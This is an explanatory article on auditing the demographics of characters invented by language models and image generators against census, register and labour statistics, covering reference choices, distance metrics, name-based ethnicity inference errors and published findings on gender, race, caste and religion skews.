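# Checking demographic representation in language model outputs against census statistics

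## What does it mean to check a model's characters against a census?

Language models and image generators often have to invent people. A user might ask for a story about a nurse, or for a sample customer to test a website on, without specifying the person's sex, ethnicity or religion, so the model fills these in. Researchers compare the demographics of the characters generated over many runs with official statistics about the real population. They usually call this an audit.

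Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, asked three image generators for "A person from Baltimore", one hundred times each. An automatic classifier sorted every portrait into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other, and the researchers compared the resulting mix with Census Bureau data for the city. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Baltimore city (County), Maryland*, a profile with population estimates for 2025, 60.6 percent of residents are Black and 32.6 percent White, counting only people who report a single race. Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, produced far too few Black faces and far too many White ones to match the city. The other two generators did not produce such a large excess of White faces. With a language model the procedure is the same, except that the auditor takes the ethnicity from a written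 profile instead of a face.

No single portrait in that set could be a mistake about Baltimore. Some 186,000 of the city's 570,000 residents are White, so a picture of a White Baltimorean shows somebody who could easily exist. And the person does not in fact exist, which leaves no true ethnicity for the model to get wrong. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, put the point generally: an invented character has no real demographic identity, and therefore no single generation is an error. (A request for a picture of the city's current mayor is another matter, since it has a right answer.)

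A set of a hundred answers has a demographic composition that can be measured. If a pollster drew Baltimore residents at random, ten White people in a row would turn up about once in 74,000 attempts. A model that returns ten White faces in a row is almost certainly not imitating a random draw from the city, even though each face is unobjectionable. Zheng and colleagues describe what is at stake as the possibility of appearing in a given role at all, which repeated generation may distribute evenly or unevenly across groups. On this view, a group's steady absence can matter even though nobody can point to a faulty output.

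An auditor can estimate the composition more precisely with more runs. For a group whose underlying share is near 60 percent, a hundred runs give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and a thousand runs about three. The runs also have to be independent. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four language models for profiles of American workers, sending each request in a fresh context so that earlier characters could not influence later ones.

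### The terms, with Baltimore as the example

An *unspecified prompt*, such as "a person from Baltimore", asks for a person and leaves their demographic attributes to the model. "A Black woman from Baltimore" specifies sex and ethnicity, so it is unspecified only for other attributes. An unspecified prompt may still name a place or a job, and auditors like to use these because both carry a good deal of demographic information.

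A prompt that leaves demographics unspecified can still require the model to choose them. Van der Linden and colleagues had their models fill in a form that required values for gender and ethnicity but suggested none. A model asked only for a short character sketch may never mention religion or ethnicity. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt and found differences that varied by model and attribute. They warn against treating results from form-like prompts as estimates of what models do spontaneously.

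The *output share* is the fraction of generated people who belong to a group, over many runs of the same prompt. For example, if 20 of 100 generated portraits show Black people, the output share is 20 percent.

A *reference* is a published statistic that records a population's makeup, such as the Census Bureau's table for Baltimore. A *comparator* is any distribution that output shares are measured against. It can be the city table, the national population, or an equal split that gives each of four groups 25 percent. The choice of comparator can turn a shortfall into an excess. The 20 percent Black share in the imaginary hundred portraits is about 41 points below the city's share and 5 points below the equal split, but it is above the national share, which is roughly one in seven.

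A *target* is a comparator that someone has adopted, with reasons, as what the outputs should match for a stated use. The Baltimore table is not a target in itself. Mucher and colleagues measure against it but expressly decline to recommend it as one. They leave that choice to the school district, which might want pictures that match its own population or pictures of a more equal world. When they write that a model overrepresents a group, they mean that the group's share is higher than in the table. Claiming that the share is too high would require a separate argument.

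Authors in this field do not consistently distinguish between the terms for the distribution they compare a model against. Mucher and colleagues call the census figures "ground truth", which is an odd term when the characters are fictional. Zheng and colleagues found the same kind of distribution called a reference, desired distribution, comparison distribution or target, typically with no justification for the one chosen. Readers of an audit would do well to check which of these the author has shown the distribution to be.

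### What the official statistics describe

In these audits, "the census" is often shorthand for several kinds of official statistics, which describe different populations. The Baltimore audit used a list from the 2010 census for its surnames. For its places, it used estimates from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau compiles from a yearly sample of addresses.

A census in the strict sense is an attempt to count everyone who lives in a territory on a given date. The 2020 US census counted 585,708 people in Baltimore. The Maryland Department of Planning's *2020 Census Profile of General Population and Housing Characteristics* classifies them as 57.3 percent Black, 26.9 percent White and 3.6 percent Asian, with Hispanic residents in a separate group. The Census Bureau's newer profile gives a Black share of 60.6 percent, about three points higher, partly because it counts Hispanic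 people within each race and again in their own row, so its rows add up to more than 100 percent. The treatment of Hispanic origin makes a larger difference to the White share, which is 32.6 percent with Hispanic people included and 26.5 percent without them. An auditor whose classifier treats Hispanic as a separate group needs the second figure.

Some countries, including South Korea, keep a population register, a running administrative list of residents and their addresses. South Korea also conducts a census, which it compiles by linking the register to other administrative records. The two sources give different official figures for the adult population, and both are valid because they cover different people. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) describes the difference. The register counts Korean nationals at their registered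 address, including those abroad for study or work, and omits foreigners. The census counts people who have lived in the country for at least three months, including foreigners. At the end of October 2024, the register held 43.9 million people aged 19 and over. The census for the following day counted 44.6 million, of whom 1.9 million were foreign residents. Among Korean nationals alone, the register counted about 1.25 million more adults than the census.

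Household surveys estimate figures for a whole population from a sample's answers. They have sampling error, which a full count does not, but they can cover topics that no register records, such as sexual orientation, for which Zheng and colleagues cite a national health survey in Brazil. Even so, official sources have gaps. Of the 12 places in their study, they found data good enough for a comparison on religion in 11, on sexual orientation in six, and on race or ethnicity in only five.

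Labour-force statistics by occupation describe the people who currently work in each job. For the United States, auditors mostly take them from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, using yearly averages published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figures exclude people who trained for an occupation and left it, or who applied and were not hired, so they can differ widely from the composition of the country. In the figures that Zheng and colleagues use, women are 49.8 percent of American residents and 33.0 percent of chief executives. The natural comparison for the prompt "a person from Baltimore" is the city's residents, but for "a nurse from Baltimore" the auditor has to choose between residents and nurses.

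The published tables also limit what anyone can check. Van der Linden and colleagues tested the shares of women and of Black workers in 41 occupations, each with at least 50,000 workers. They could not test the share of Black women because the yearly tables do not report that combination, and they had no figures for non-binary workers.

### From television to language models

Communication researchers in the United States were counting the characters in television drama and comparing the totals with the census by the 1950s, long before language models existed. From the late 1960s, George Gerbner's group at the University of Pennsylvania did this year after year, coding the characters in a sample of programmes by sex, age and race. Women were about half of the population but a minority on the screen. Zheng and colleagues trace their concern with patterned absence to this tradition, and in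 particular to the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who wrote in 1978 of the "symbolic annihilation" of women in the mass media. Like generated characters, television characters have no true demographic identity that the scriptwriter could have got wrong. But a researcher can count every character in a season of television, whereas a model can keep generating characters indefinitely, and its output depends on the prompt that the auditor wrote.

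In 2015 Kay and colleagues applied the comparison to software, checking Google's image search results for occupations against American labour statistics. Another group repeated the exercise in 2020 and found that women were still underrepresented, as were people of colour. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, then compared the labour statistics and the 2020 search results with the output of two image generators, DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, for the same occupations. DALL-E 2 showed almost no women among chief executives and computer programmers, while Stable Diffusion showed almost only women among nurses and housekeepers. Of 43 occupations, only eight for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion came within five points of the official share of women. Naik and Nushi, who work at Microsoft, concluded that the generators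 were a step back even from image search. Newer models have long since replaced both systems, so these figures don't describe current ones. However, given the bare prompt "person", DALL-E 2 produced 70 percent men and Stable Diffusion 66 percent women, which suggests that an auditor should not expect a skew to run in the same direction from one model to the next.

Journalists took up the method in the same year, when Nicoletti and Bass of Bloomberg generated 300 images for each of 14 prompts. Studies of language models used larger samples because text is easy to produce. *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases* is based on 500,000 outputs from five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, in response to open-ended prompts that named no identity. Van der Linden and colleagues collected over 1.5 million profiles.

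### Who makes the comparison now

Most of the people named so far are academic computer scientists interested in fairness. They care about who appears as a lawyer or an engineer in text and pictures that many people see. Others check a model's characters against a census for a more practical reason.

Mucher and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, consider how schools could audit AI tools before buying them. American public schools are under pressure to adopt these tools, and a district might want to know what a product shows children who ask for a picture of a lawyer. The district would be on weak legal ground if it demanded a certain racial mix. The Supreme Court has called racial balancing unconstitutional, and ordering a company to meet demographic quotas in its pictures could count as compelled speech. Mucher and colleagues argue that measuring the pictures against public statistics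 avoids the problem, because the district learns what the product does without requiring any particular result. This is a legal reason to use the statistics as a reference and not as a target, but the argument is untested, and they write only that such audits "arguably" fall on the permissible side. Their public tool, *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, runs the whole procedure on a model of the user's choice, generating 15,000 images over some hours.

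Medical teachers have also begun to use language models, as a cheap source of practice patients, and students who meet only one sort of patient may learn the wrong expectations. *Demographic biases in AI generated simulated patient cohorts*, published in November 2025, compared 250 invented British patients from each of two OpenAI models with the 2021 census of England and Wales. Neither model produced anyone under 25. That gap is clear, but the census is only an approximate reference for British patients. It leaves out Scotland and Northern Ireland, and it describes residents, who are on average younger and healthier than the people who see a doctor.

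Survey researchers have the closest tie to official statistics. Some use a language model to simulate respondents, for instance to test a questionnaire before giving it to real people. *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (2024) instructed ChatGPT to draw repeated random samples of the American population and compared the averages with the census and with social surveys. Unlike a request for a person from Baltimore, this instruction specifies the population the model should reproduce, so the census is a reasonable target. Song and Hong examined a set of one million Korean personas (profiles of fictitious people) that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in April 2026. They used the register as their main reference because Korean election pollsters have to weight their samples to it. They consider agreement on sex, age and region a preliminary check, because a set of personas can match the country perfectly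 on all three and still answer questions quite differently from its people.

*Missing the Margins*, a review of 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups, found that more than a third never define the population their findings apply to. Of the papers that do define one, a large majority study only the United States.

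## How is the comparison calculated, and where can the measurement fail?

The arithmetic of an audit is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose official statistics put 70 percent of a country's residents in ethnic group A, 20 percent in group B and 10 percent in group C. An auditor sends a language model a prompt that doesn't specify ethnicity, such as "describe someone who lives here", 500 times, each in a new conversation. The auditor normally leaves the temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are, at its default, as van der Linden and colleagues did to approximate ordinary use.

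The auditor then matches each character's ethnicity label to an official group. Some labels have no match, which happened with 29 percent of the characters from Claude Sonnet 5 in a test by Zheng and colleagues. Suppose here that all 500 characters match a group and the counts are 440, 45 and 15.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official share | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Output share | 88% | 9% | 3% |
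| Gap in percentage points | +18 | −11 | −7 |
| Representation ratio | 1.26 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The gap is the output share minus the official share, and the representation ratio is the output share divided by the official share. The two measures can rank groups differently. Group C has the smallest gap of the three groups but also the lowest ratio, because its output share is only three-tenths of its official share. This also happens in real audits. Van der Linden and colleagues found White workers 31 points below their official share on average and Black workers 9 points below, and noted that the 9 points were a far larger fraction of the group's official share.

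The gap between the largest and the smallest group is also wider, at 85 points in the outputs compared with 60 in the population. This is amplification relative to the reference. We can't tell from population figures whether the model also amplifies its training data.

### Putting the difference into one number

Auditors who compare many prompts or models usually want a single figure for each. The simplest is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

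½ × (0.18 + 0.11 + 0.07) = 0.18

The total is halved because every point that one group gains is a point that another loses. The result means that 18 of every 100 characters would have to change group for the outputs to match the table. It also means that no group or combination of groups can be off by more than 18 points. Groups B and C together reach that limit, with 30 percent of the population and 12 percent of the outputs.

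Song and Hong make this distance easier to judge by converting it into the number of people a pollster would have to interview at random for the worst-case margin of error to equal the distance. A distance of 0.18 corresponds to about 30 people. The conversion only gives a sense of scale, because a model's skew, unlike a survey's margin of error, doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with the midpoint between them. If p is a group's official share, q its output share and m the average of the two, the formula is

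½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The midpoints here are 79, 14.5 and 6.5 percent, and the result is about 0.037. One way to understand this number is as a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the population and the model, draws one person from whichever came up, and reveals only that person's group. On average this supplies 0.037 of the one bit of information needed to tell which source it was. A single character gives very little away, even though 500 of them leave no doubt.

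The same outputs therefore score 0.18 on one measure and 0.037 on another, although both run from 0 to 1. Some researchers also report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which would be 0.19 here, because the root, unlike the divergence itself, meets the mathematical definition of a distance. Figures from two audits are comparable only if both used the same formula.

Entropy needs no official table at all. It measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its groups:

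−Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits when everyone belongs to one group, and 1.58 bits when three groups are equal. The population in the example has an entropy of 1.16 bits and the outputs 0.63, so the model's characters are much less varied than the residents. Van der Linden and colleagues used entropy, together with the share of the most common group, to detect modal output, in which a model gives the most likely group nearly every time. But entropy does not depend on which group has which share. If a model made 88 percent of its characters members of the tiny group C, and 9 and 3 percent members of the other two, its outputs would also have an entropy of 0.63 bits.

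### How much could be chance?

For a share p of n outputs, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 outputs, that gives 88 percent plus or minus 2.8 points for group A, 9 plus or minus 2.5 for group B and 3 plus or minus 1.5 for group C. The official shares are all far outside these ranges, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the differences. However, the ratio for group C is imprecise and could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.45.

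With 30 outputs, the margin for group A widens to nearly 12 points, and group C becomes almost impossible to study. A model with an underlying share of 3 percent for group C would produce no members of the group in 40 percent of audits this size, and even a model that followed the official shares exactly would produce none in about 4 percent. The measured ratio for group C can also only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 and so on, because the number of characters must be whole.

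Small samples also inflate distances. Chance gaps can be positive or negative, so they average out over many audits, but a distance can't fall below zero, so noise can only raise a perfect model's score. A model that matched the table exactly would show an average total variation distance of about 0.08 in audits of 30 outputs, and about 0.02 in audits of 500. A distance of 0.08 from 30 outputs is therefore not evidence of a mismatch. Auditors can account for this by simulating a perfect model with the same number of runs and comparing its score with the real model's. Zheng and colleagues, who collected 30 outputs for each combination of prompt and model, did this and got a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.03 for the simulated model, against 0.5 to 0.6 for the real models.

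### Many occupations at once

An audit of 41 occupations produces 41 tables for each model. To summarise them, researchers plot every occupation as a point, with a group's official share on the horizontal axis and its output share on the vertical one. If a model reproduced the official figures, every point would lie on the diagonal. A regression fits a line through the actual points, and its two parts describe two kinds of error. In its simplest form the line is

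output share = median + shift + slope × (official share − median)

where the median is the group's official share in the middle occupation. The shift, which statisticians call the intercept, is a uniform error: the model adds or removes about the same amount in every job. A slope above 1 is exaggeration, since differences between occupations come out larger than they are.

Suppose women are 40 percent of workers in the median occupation, and the fitted line has a shift of +5 points and a slope of 1.5. An occupation that is 40 percent female is then 45 percent female in the outputs. One that is 60 percent female rises to 75 percent, but one that is 20 percent female falls to 15 percent, despite the upward shift. The last two occupations are 40 points apart in the official figures and 60 points apart in the outputs.

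Van der Linden and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, because a straight line can run below zero or above 100 percent, and then convert the results back into percentage points. The resulting slope can be misread. A slope well below 1 ordinarily suggests that a model softens the differences between occupations, but the slope for Black workers was that low because the models produced hardly any Black workers in most jobs, and a line close to zero is necessarily flat.

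Pooling the models can also mislead. A single regression across all four models put women 6.1 percentage points below their official share at the median occupation. Separate regressions put them 7 to 11 points above it for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and 7.6 points below it for Gemini. The pooled figure therefore has the wrong direction for three of the four models. Those three also gave nearly every character in a typical occupation the same gender, so the curve mainly shows in which jobs the default switches from men to women.

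### Reading ethnicity from names

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows each character's group. This is mostly a safe assumption for gender, because English texts usually contain gendered pronouns and titles. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to find such words in generated stories. In a check on 4,600 texts, 98 percent of the gender references it identified were correct, and it found 97 percent of those present.

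Often the only clue to a character's ethnicity is their name, so auditors infer the group from that. The methods come from research on real people, chiefly American voters. In that research, they combine the racial make-up of everyone who shares a person's surname with that of the person's neighbourhood. A few southern states record voters' own answers about race, so researchers can count the mistakes. The first column of figures below is for voters in North Carolina and comes from *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021). The other two come from *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026), which covers 38 million voters in six states and also uses first names.

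| Voters the method put in the wrong group | Surname and place | First name, surname and place: women | First name, surname and place: men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.5% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| Black | 29.1% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| Hispanic | 30.3% | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Asian | 36.2% | 44.8% | 35.2% |

Part of the difference between women and men comes from marriage. When a woman takes the surname of a husband from another group, these methods will often classify her as a member of his group.

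Errors of this size could produce much of the skew in the worked example. If a model matches the official table perfectly, with 70, 20 and 10 percent, but the auditor's method misclassifies 30 percent of group B and 35 percent of group C as group A, the measured shares will be 79.5, 14 and 6.5 percent. The total variation distance is then 0.095, which is more than half of the 0.18 in the example and comes entirely from the auditor's method. In practice, the method also misclassifies some of group A as B or C, which partly cancels these errors.

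Classification errors don't always cancel out. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, ran ten classification tools on nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters, a quarter of them Black. A tool that used only surnames labelled 82 percent of the Black voters as White and put the Black share of the sample at 5.5 percent. An auditor of fictional characters often has to rely on surnames too, since a character in a short story seldom has an address that could improve the guess.

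Using a language model to read the names can also distort the comparison, because the model may leave some groups unlabelled more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89 percent of those labels were correct. It left 75 percent of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18 percent of Hispanic voters. Among the labelled voters, the Black share was therefore 9.7 percent instead of 25 percent. An auditor who counted only labelled cases would have found a large shortfall caused by the model's missing labels, not by the material being audited. Confidence thresholds, which discard uncertain names, cause a similar problem. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that these thresholds disproportionately exclude people from Asian countries.

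A better approach is to count fractions. If 60 percent of people with a certain first name are Black and 40 percent are White, each character with that name adds 0.6 to the Black total and 0.4 to the White total. Assigning everyone to the most likely group instead creates a systematic error. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) gives the example of a researcher who counts every Miaoran as a woman because a tool rates the name as 60 percent female. In the voter sample, one tool's most likely labels gave a Black share of 22.2 percent, while its probabilities gave 24.7 percent, almost exactly the true share.

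Fractional counting still depends on where the frequencies come from. With surnames alone, fractional counts missed the Black share in that sample by ten points, in part because surname frequencies reflect the national population, in which the Black share is much lower. This is a problem for an audit because the method pulls the estimate toward the national population when the auditor is trying to find out whether the outputs differ from it.

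The source of the frequencies can also be skewed. Shieh and colleagues needed first names, which the Census Bureau did not publish at the time, so they took them from Florida's voter register, where 64 percent of people are White, against 59 percent nationally. Another source, American mortgage applications, is 82 percent White and only 4 percent Black. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* corrects for this by scaling each group's mortgage records to match its census total. The tools are even more uneven outside the United States. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* tested one commercial product on researchers' names. The product did well on Polish and Vietnamese names, did poorly on Nepalese ones, and failed to recognise many Latin American names.

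*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* argues that nobody can estimate the error of such a method in a new setting without asking the people concerned. Fictional characters can't be asked, and they have no ethnicity beyond what the text gives them. An audit by names therefore measures only how often the model uses names that are common in a group. That can still be worth knowing. Shieh and colleagues chose names because psychologists have found that they bring group stereotypes to readers' minds. The published error rates for voters are only a rough guide to how ambiguous the names in a set of stories are, and an honest report would describe the results in terms of "names typical of group B".

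### Characters whose group is never stated

The strictest way to avoid guessing is to accept only what a text says outright. Zheng and colleagues did this and didn't let their software infer demographics from names, jobs or customs. When prompts didn't ask for demographics, nearly every text revealed the character's gender. But for all six models, the typical batch of 30 texts never explicitly stated a character's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The demographic mix that appears without being requested could therefore be measured only for gender.

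Shares computed only from the few texts that mention ethnicity can be misleading, because writers tend to leave the majority's ethnicity unstated and to name an ethnicity when it departs from the expected one, a habit linguists call markedness. Suppose the model in the worked example states ethnicity for 10 percent of its group A characters and 60 percent of the others. Of the 500 characters, 80 then have a stated ethnicity: 44 in group A, 27 in group B and 9 in group C. Their shares are 55, 34 and 11 percent. An auditor who counted only those 80 would conclude that the model underrepresents the majority, even though group A makes up 88 percent of the 500 characters.

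When outputs leave an attribute unstated, auditors can require the model to state it, as van der Linden and colleagues did with their form. This produces a requested composition, which can differ from the spontaneous one. Zheng and colleagues compared the two for nurses, engineers and chief executives in four countries. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 79 percent of the characters women when the prompt didn't mention gender, 48 percent when it asked for gender, and 67 percent when it also asked for ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. For Qwen3.7-Max, the share rose from 57 percent with no mention of gender to 79 percent when the prompt asked for gender and 86 percent when it asked for all four attributes. However, the Qwen requests went through two different providers, so the prompt wording may not be the only cause. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share was 99 percent or more with all three prompts.

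No single correction could convert between the requested and spontaneous compositions, since the shifts differ in size and even in direction. An auditor should choose which to collect based on the product. A company that generates customer profiles with a field for ethnicity needs the requested composition. For a story-writing tool, the spontaneous composition matters, though it is much harder to measure.

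### One wording out of many

The language or wording of a prompt can change the shares even when the prompt asks for the same information. In a trial run with one DeepSeek model, Zheng and colleagues sent matching prompts in English and Chinese. Women were 68 percent of the characters in English and 43 percent in Chinese. Switching from neutral wording to wording that asked for realism had a much smaller effect than switching languages, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.02 versus 0.13. Their main study used one family of neutral English prompts. This allows a consistent comparison between models, but it doesn't show how far the results would hold for users who write differently.

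Van der Linden and colleagues also used a single template, "Generate a profile for" a given job "in the United States", and say that their findings hold for that wording. Nobody can fully repeat the study with other wordings, because the providers have since withdrawn some of the models.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of telling a model which demographic group to portray. The model's self-descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt identified the person through a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez", or through a short interview than when it labelled the group directly. This supports the general worry about wording only indirectly, because it concerns how a model portrays a group, not how often the group appears.

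An auditor collecting 500 outputs could write ten paraphrases of a prompt and send each one 50 times, instead of sending one prompt 500 times. The differences between the paraphrases would show how much of an 18-point gap depends on the wording. The usual margin of error covers only the variation from repeating the same prompt, so a very large sample from one prompt can give a precise result for wording that few users would use.

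### Averages and combinations

Summaries can hide errors that the individual figures show. If a model overstates the share of women by 30 points in one occupation and understates it by 30 in another, the average gap is zero, but the average absolute gap, which ignores the sign, is 30. Auditors therefore need to take the absolute error in each occupation before averaging. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced the population figures with an equal split between groups. GPT-5.6's overall score changed by only 0.07, from 0.56 to 0.49, but the individual scores behind it moved by an average of 0.36, some up and some down.

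A similar problem arises when an audit checks one attribute at a time. The shares of each ethnic group and of each sex are marginal distributions, while the joint distribution gives the share of every combination, such as women in group B. Suppose men and women are equally common in all three groups of the worked example, and a model returns exactly 70, 20 and 10 percent for the groups and exactly half women. All of those women could still be from group A, leaving only men in groups B and C. Both marginal checks would give a perfect score of zero, but the total variation distance between the joint distributions would be 0.30.

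NVIDIA's million Korean personas are a less extreme case. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found that they match official figures on single attributes but not on three combinations of attributes, including university subject by occupation. Song and Hong found a closer match for the combination of sex, age and province. After weighting the personas so that each single attribute matched the population register exactly, they found a remaining distance of 0.007. The distance would have been 0.052 if the personas had the right totals but the three attributes were combined at random. The two results are compatible because Bae examined combinations of attributes that the dataset's documentation describes as independent of each other.

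Checking combinations takes far more data than checking totals. Two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces make 204 combinations. Song and Hong calculate that even a million personas drawn at random from the register itself would show a distance of about 0.005. With 500 personas, the distance would exceed 0.2, because the combinations would average fewer than three personas each and many would have one or none.

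## What have audits of language models found?

Most audits find that the people a model invents are less varied than the population. For a given prompt, most of these people usually belong to one group, and almost none belong to the smallest groups. The audits agree much less about which group is most common. Women outnumber men in most recent audits, but not all, and the share of White characters ranges from far below the official figure to 99 percent.

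### Caste and religion in Indian stories

Births, weddings and funerals in India differ by religion and caste, so a story about one of them tends to reveal the family's background. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) used this to audit OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* They collected 7,200 stories set in the states of Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Odisha and Tamil Nadu. Half of the prompts asked only for a 500-word story about, for instance, a wedding in Tamil Nadu, and the researchers inferred the religion from details such as a mosque or Vedic chants. The other half also asked for the caste of the main participants where relevant, so the caste results, unlike the religion results, come from stories in which the model was asked to specify it.

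The Indian government groups thousands of castes into a few legal categories for its affirmative action programmes. Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes make up about two-thirds of the population. The remaining castes, the General Castes, include Brahmins and are socially dominant. Seth and colleagues looked up each caste in the government's lists and compared each category's share with 2011 figures for the same state.

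With the plain prompt, the General Castes were represented far above their population share in all four states. In birth stories, the excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In stories about deaths, it ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Each figure is based on only about 100 stories, but chance can't explain gaps this large.

Hindus were also overrepresented in all four states and for all three rituals. Muslims, who are 14 percent of Indians, were nearly absent. The researchers excluded the roughly 8 percent of stories that had no clear religion, too few to change the results much.

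The researchers then tested whether a nudge would make the model vary its characters. They pasted the earlier stories into the prompt and asked for "another story" or "a different story", without telling the model to vary caste or religion. The effects on caste were large but erratic. In birth stories from Rajasthan, asking for "another" story pushed the General Castes below their population share, while asking for "a different" one brought all four categories close to it. In Uttar Pradesh, the General Castes were still 43 percentage points above their share even with a nudge. The religious mix barely changed in three of the states. In Odisha, the Hindu share fell, but mostly in favor of followers of tribal religions, and the Muslim share barely rose.

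These tribal characters were often thinly drawn, and the stories tended to call them "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the highest rate of invented caste names (those found in no official list or web search), at 18 percent compared with 2 to 5 percent in the other states. An auditor who checked only the shares would have counted some of this as an improvement.

Marriages between the broad caste categories were also much more common in the wedding stories than in reality, where many families still oppose them. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may assign the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately. If three categories made up 30, 50 and 20 percent of a state and couples formed at random, 62 percent of marriages would be between people from different categories. The rates in the stories were mostly close to what this sort of calculation predicts. A model could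 therefore give brides and grooms castes in the right overall proportions and still pair them in ways that rarely occur.

The audit covers only one model, now several generations old, and all its prompts were in English. Seth and colleagues expect similar results from other models because the models' training data overlaps, but they did not test this.

### One default for each occupation

In the United States, the clearest evidence of concentration comes from van der Linden and colleagues. They generated at least 1,000 worker profiles for each combination of 41 occupations and four models, and compared the profiles with 2023 averages from the Current Population Survey.

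The models usually gave nearly all characters in an occupation the same gender. Even Gemini, the most varied of the four, gave 89 percent of characters in the typical occupation the same gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the gender the model favored was the less common one in the real workforce.

In 20 of these 27 reversals, a job held mostly by men became one held mostly by women in the model's output. Only 23 percent of American chefs are women, for example, but women made up between 59 and 100 percent of the chefs in each of the four models' outputs. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. It made 85 percent of its software developers and 78 percent of its engineers women, compared with 20 and 15 percent in the official figures.

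The table shows how the models differ. The first two rows give the share of the most common group in the typical occupation. The other rows, from a separate regression for each model, give the percentage-point difference from the official share at each group's median occupation.

| | GPT-4 | Mistral | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gender | 99% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Most common racial or ethnic group | 79% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
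| Women | +10.7 | +6.9 | +9.1 | −7.6 |
| White | −23.7 | −34.6 | −17.7 | −44.3 |
| Black | −10.9 | −11.1 | −10.6 | −10.8 |
| Hispanic | +4.7 | +12.5 | −0.5 | +6.8 |
| Asian | −2.8 | −4.1 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The four models' figures are most similar in the row for Black workers. The official Black share in the median occupation is about 11 percent, so a shortfall of nearly 11 points means almost no Black workers appear. They appeared in substantial numbers in only a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

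Gemini spread its characters across racial groups about as widely as the real workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 bits compared with 1.32 in the official figures. It also had the largest White shortfall of the four. Its profiles had roughly the right amount of variety but the wrong mix of groups. (Part of the White shortfall in every model comes from the way the official categories overlap.)

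Even Gemini assigned almost everyone in some jobs to a single group. It made 99.9 percent of housekeepers and 96 percent of cooks Hispanic. In all four models, the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 percentage points above the official share of roughly half.

Across all occupations and models, the share of Asian workers averaged 12 percentage points above the official figure, but in three of the four models it was slightly below the official figure at the median occupation. The average is high because these models greatly overrepresented Asian workers in a few occupations. Mistral's Asian share was 87 points above the official figure among biologists, and DeepSeek's was 82 points above among librarians.

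### Race and the smallest groups

Shieh and colleagues found that language models overrepresented White Americans in 500,000 short stories about Americans at school, at work and in personal relationships. In the 41-occupation results, by contrast, White Americans were underrepresented. Shieh and colleagues collected their stories from five models in the second half of 2023.

In stories where the characters had equal standing, 71 to 84 percent of characters were White, depending on the model and setting. The median representation ratio for White characters was 1.25 in school stories and 1.34 in workplace stories. The ratios for all minority groups were below 1. In workplace stories, they ranged from 0.22 for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin (whose reference figure the researchers had to estimate) to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders.

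The researchers calculated these ratios from first names, dividing each name among racial and ethnic groups according to the share of people with that name in each group, so even very common names in the stories add to the minority totals. About 75 percent of people called Sarah in the name data are White. A model that named every character Sarah would therefore score as 75 percent White, which is within the range of the real models. For this reason, the ratios probably understate how rarely the stories used names typical of minorities. In the school stories with characters of equal standing, Sarah appeared 11,699 times, while Maria, the most frequent name typical of Hispanic Americans, appeared 550 times.

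The problem is worst for the smallest groups. The stories contained almost no names with more than a 10 percent chance of belonging to a Native American, or more than a 24 percent chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander. The Pacific Islander ratio of 0.66, which looks fairly good next to the others, must therefore come almost entirely from names that mostly belong to people from other groups. For a group this small, a ratio based on fractions of names is little evidence of whether a reader would ever recognise a character as a member.

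Non-binary characters made up less than 0.5 percent in nearly all cases, with a median ratio of 0.10. Fewer than 3 percent of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

The shares changed sharply when the prompt introduced unequal roles, such as a star student helping a struggling one. In the school stories, Maria was the star 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times. The figures for Sarah were 10,925 and 5,939. Pooling all the characters would have shown many more Hispanic names but hidden that nearly all of the additional characters needed help. The study's most extreme ratios, some above 1,000, are less informative because they involve characters who hardly ever appeared as the star.

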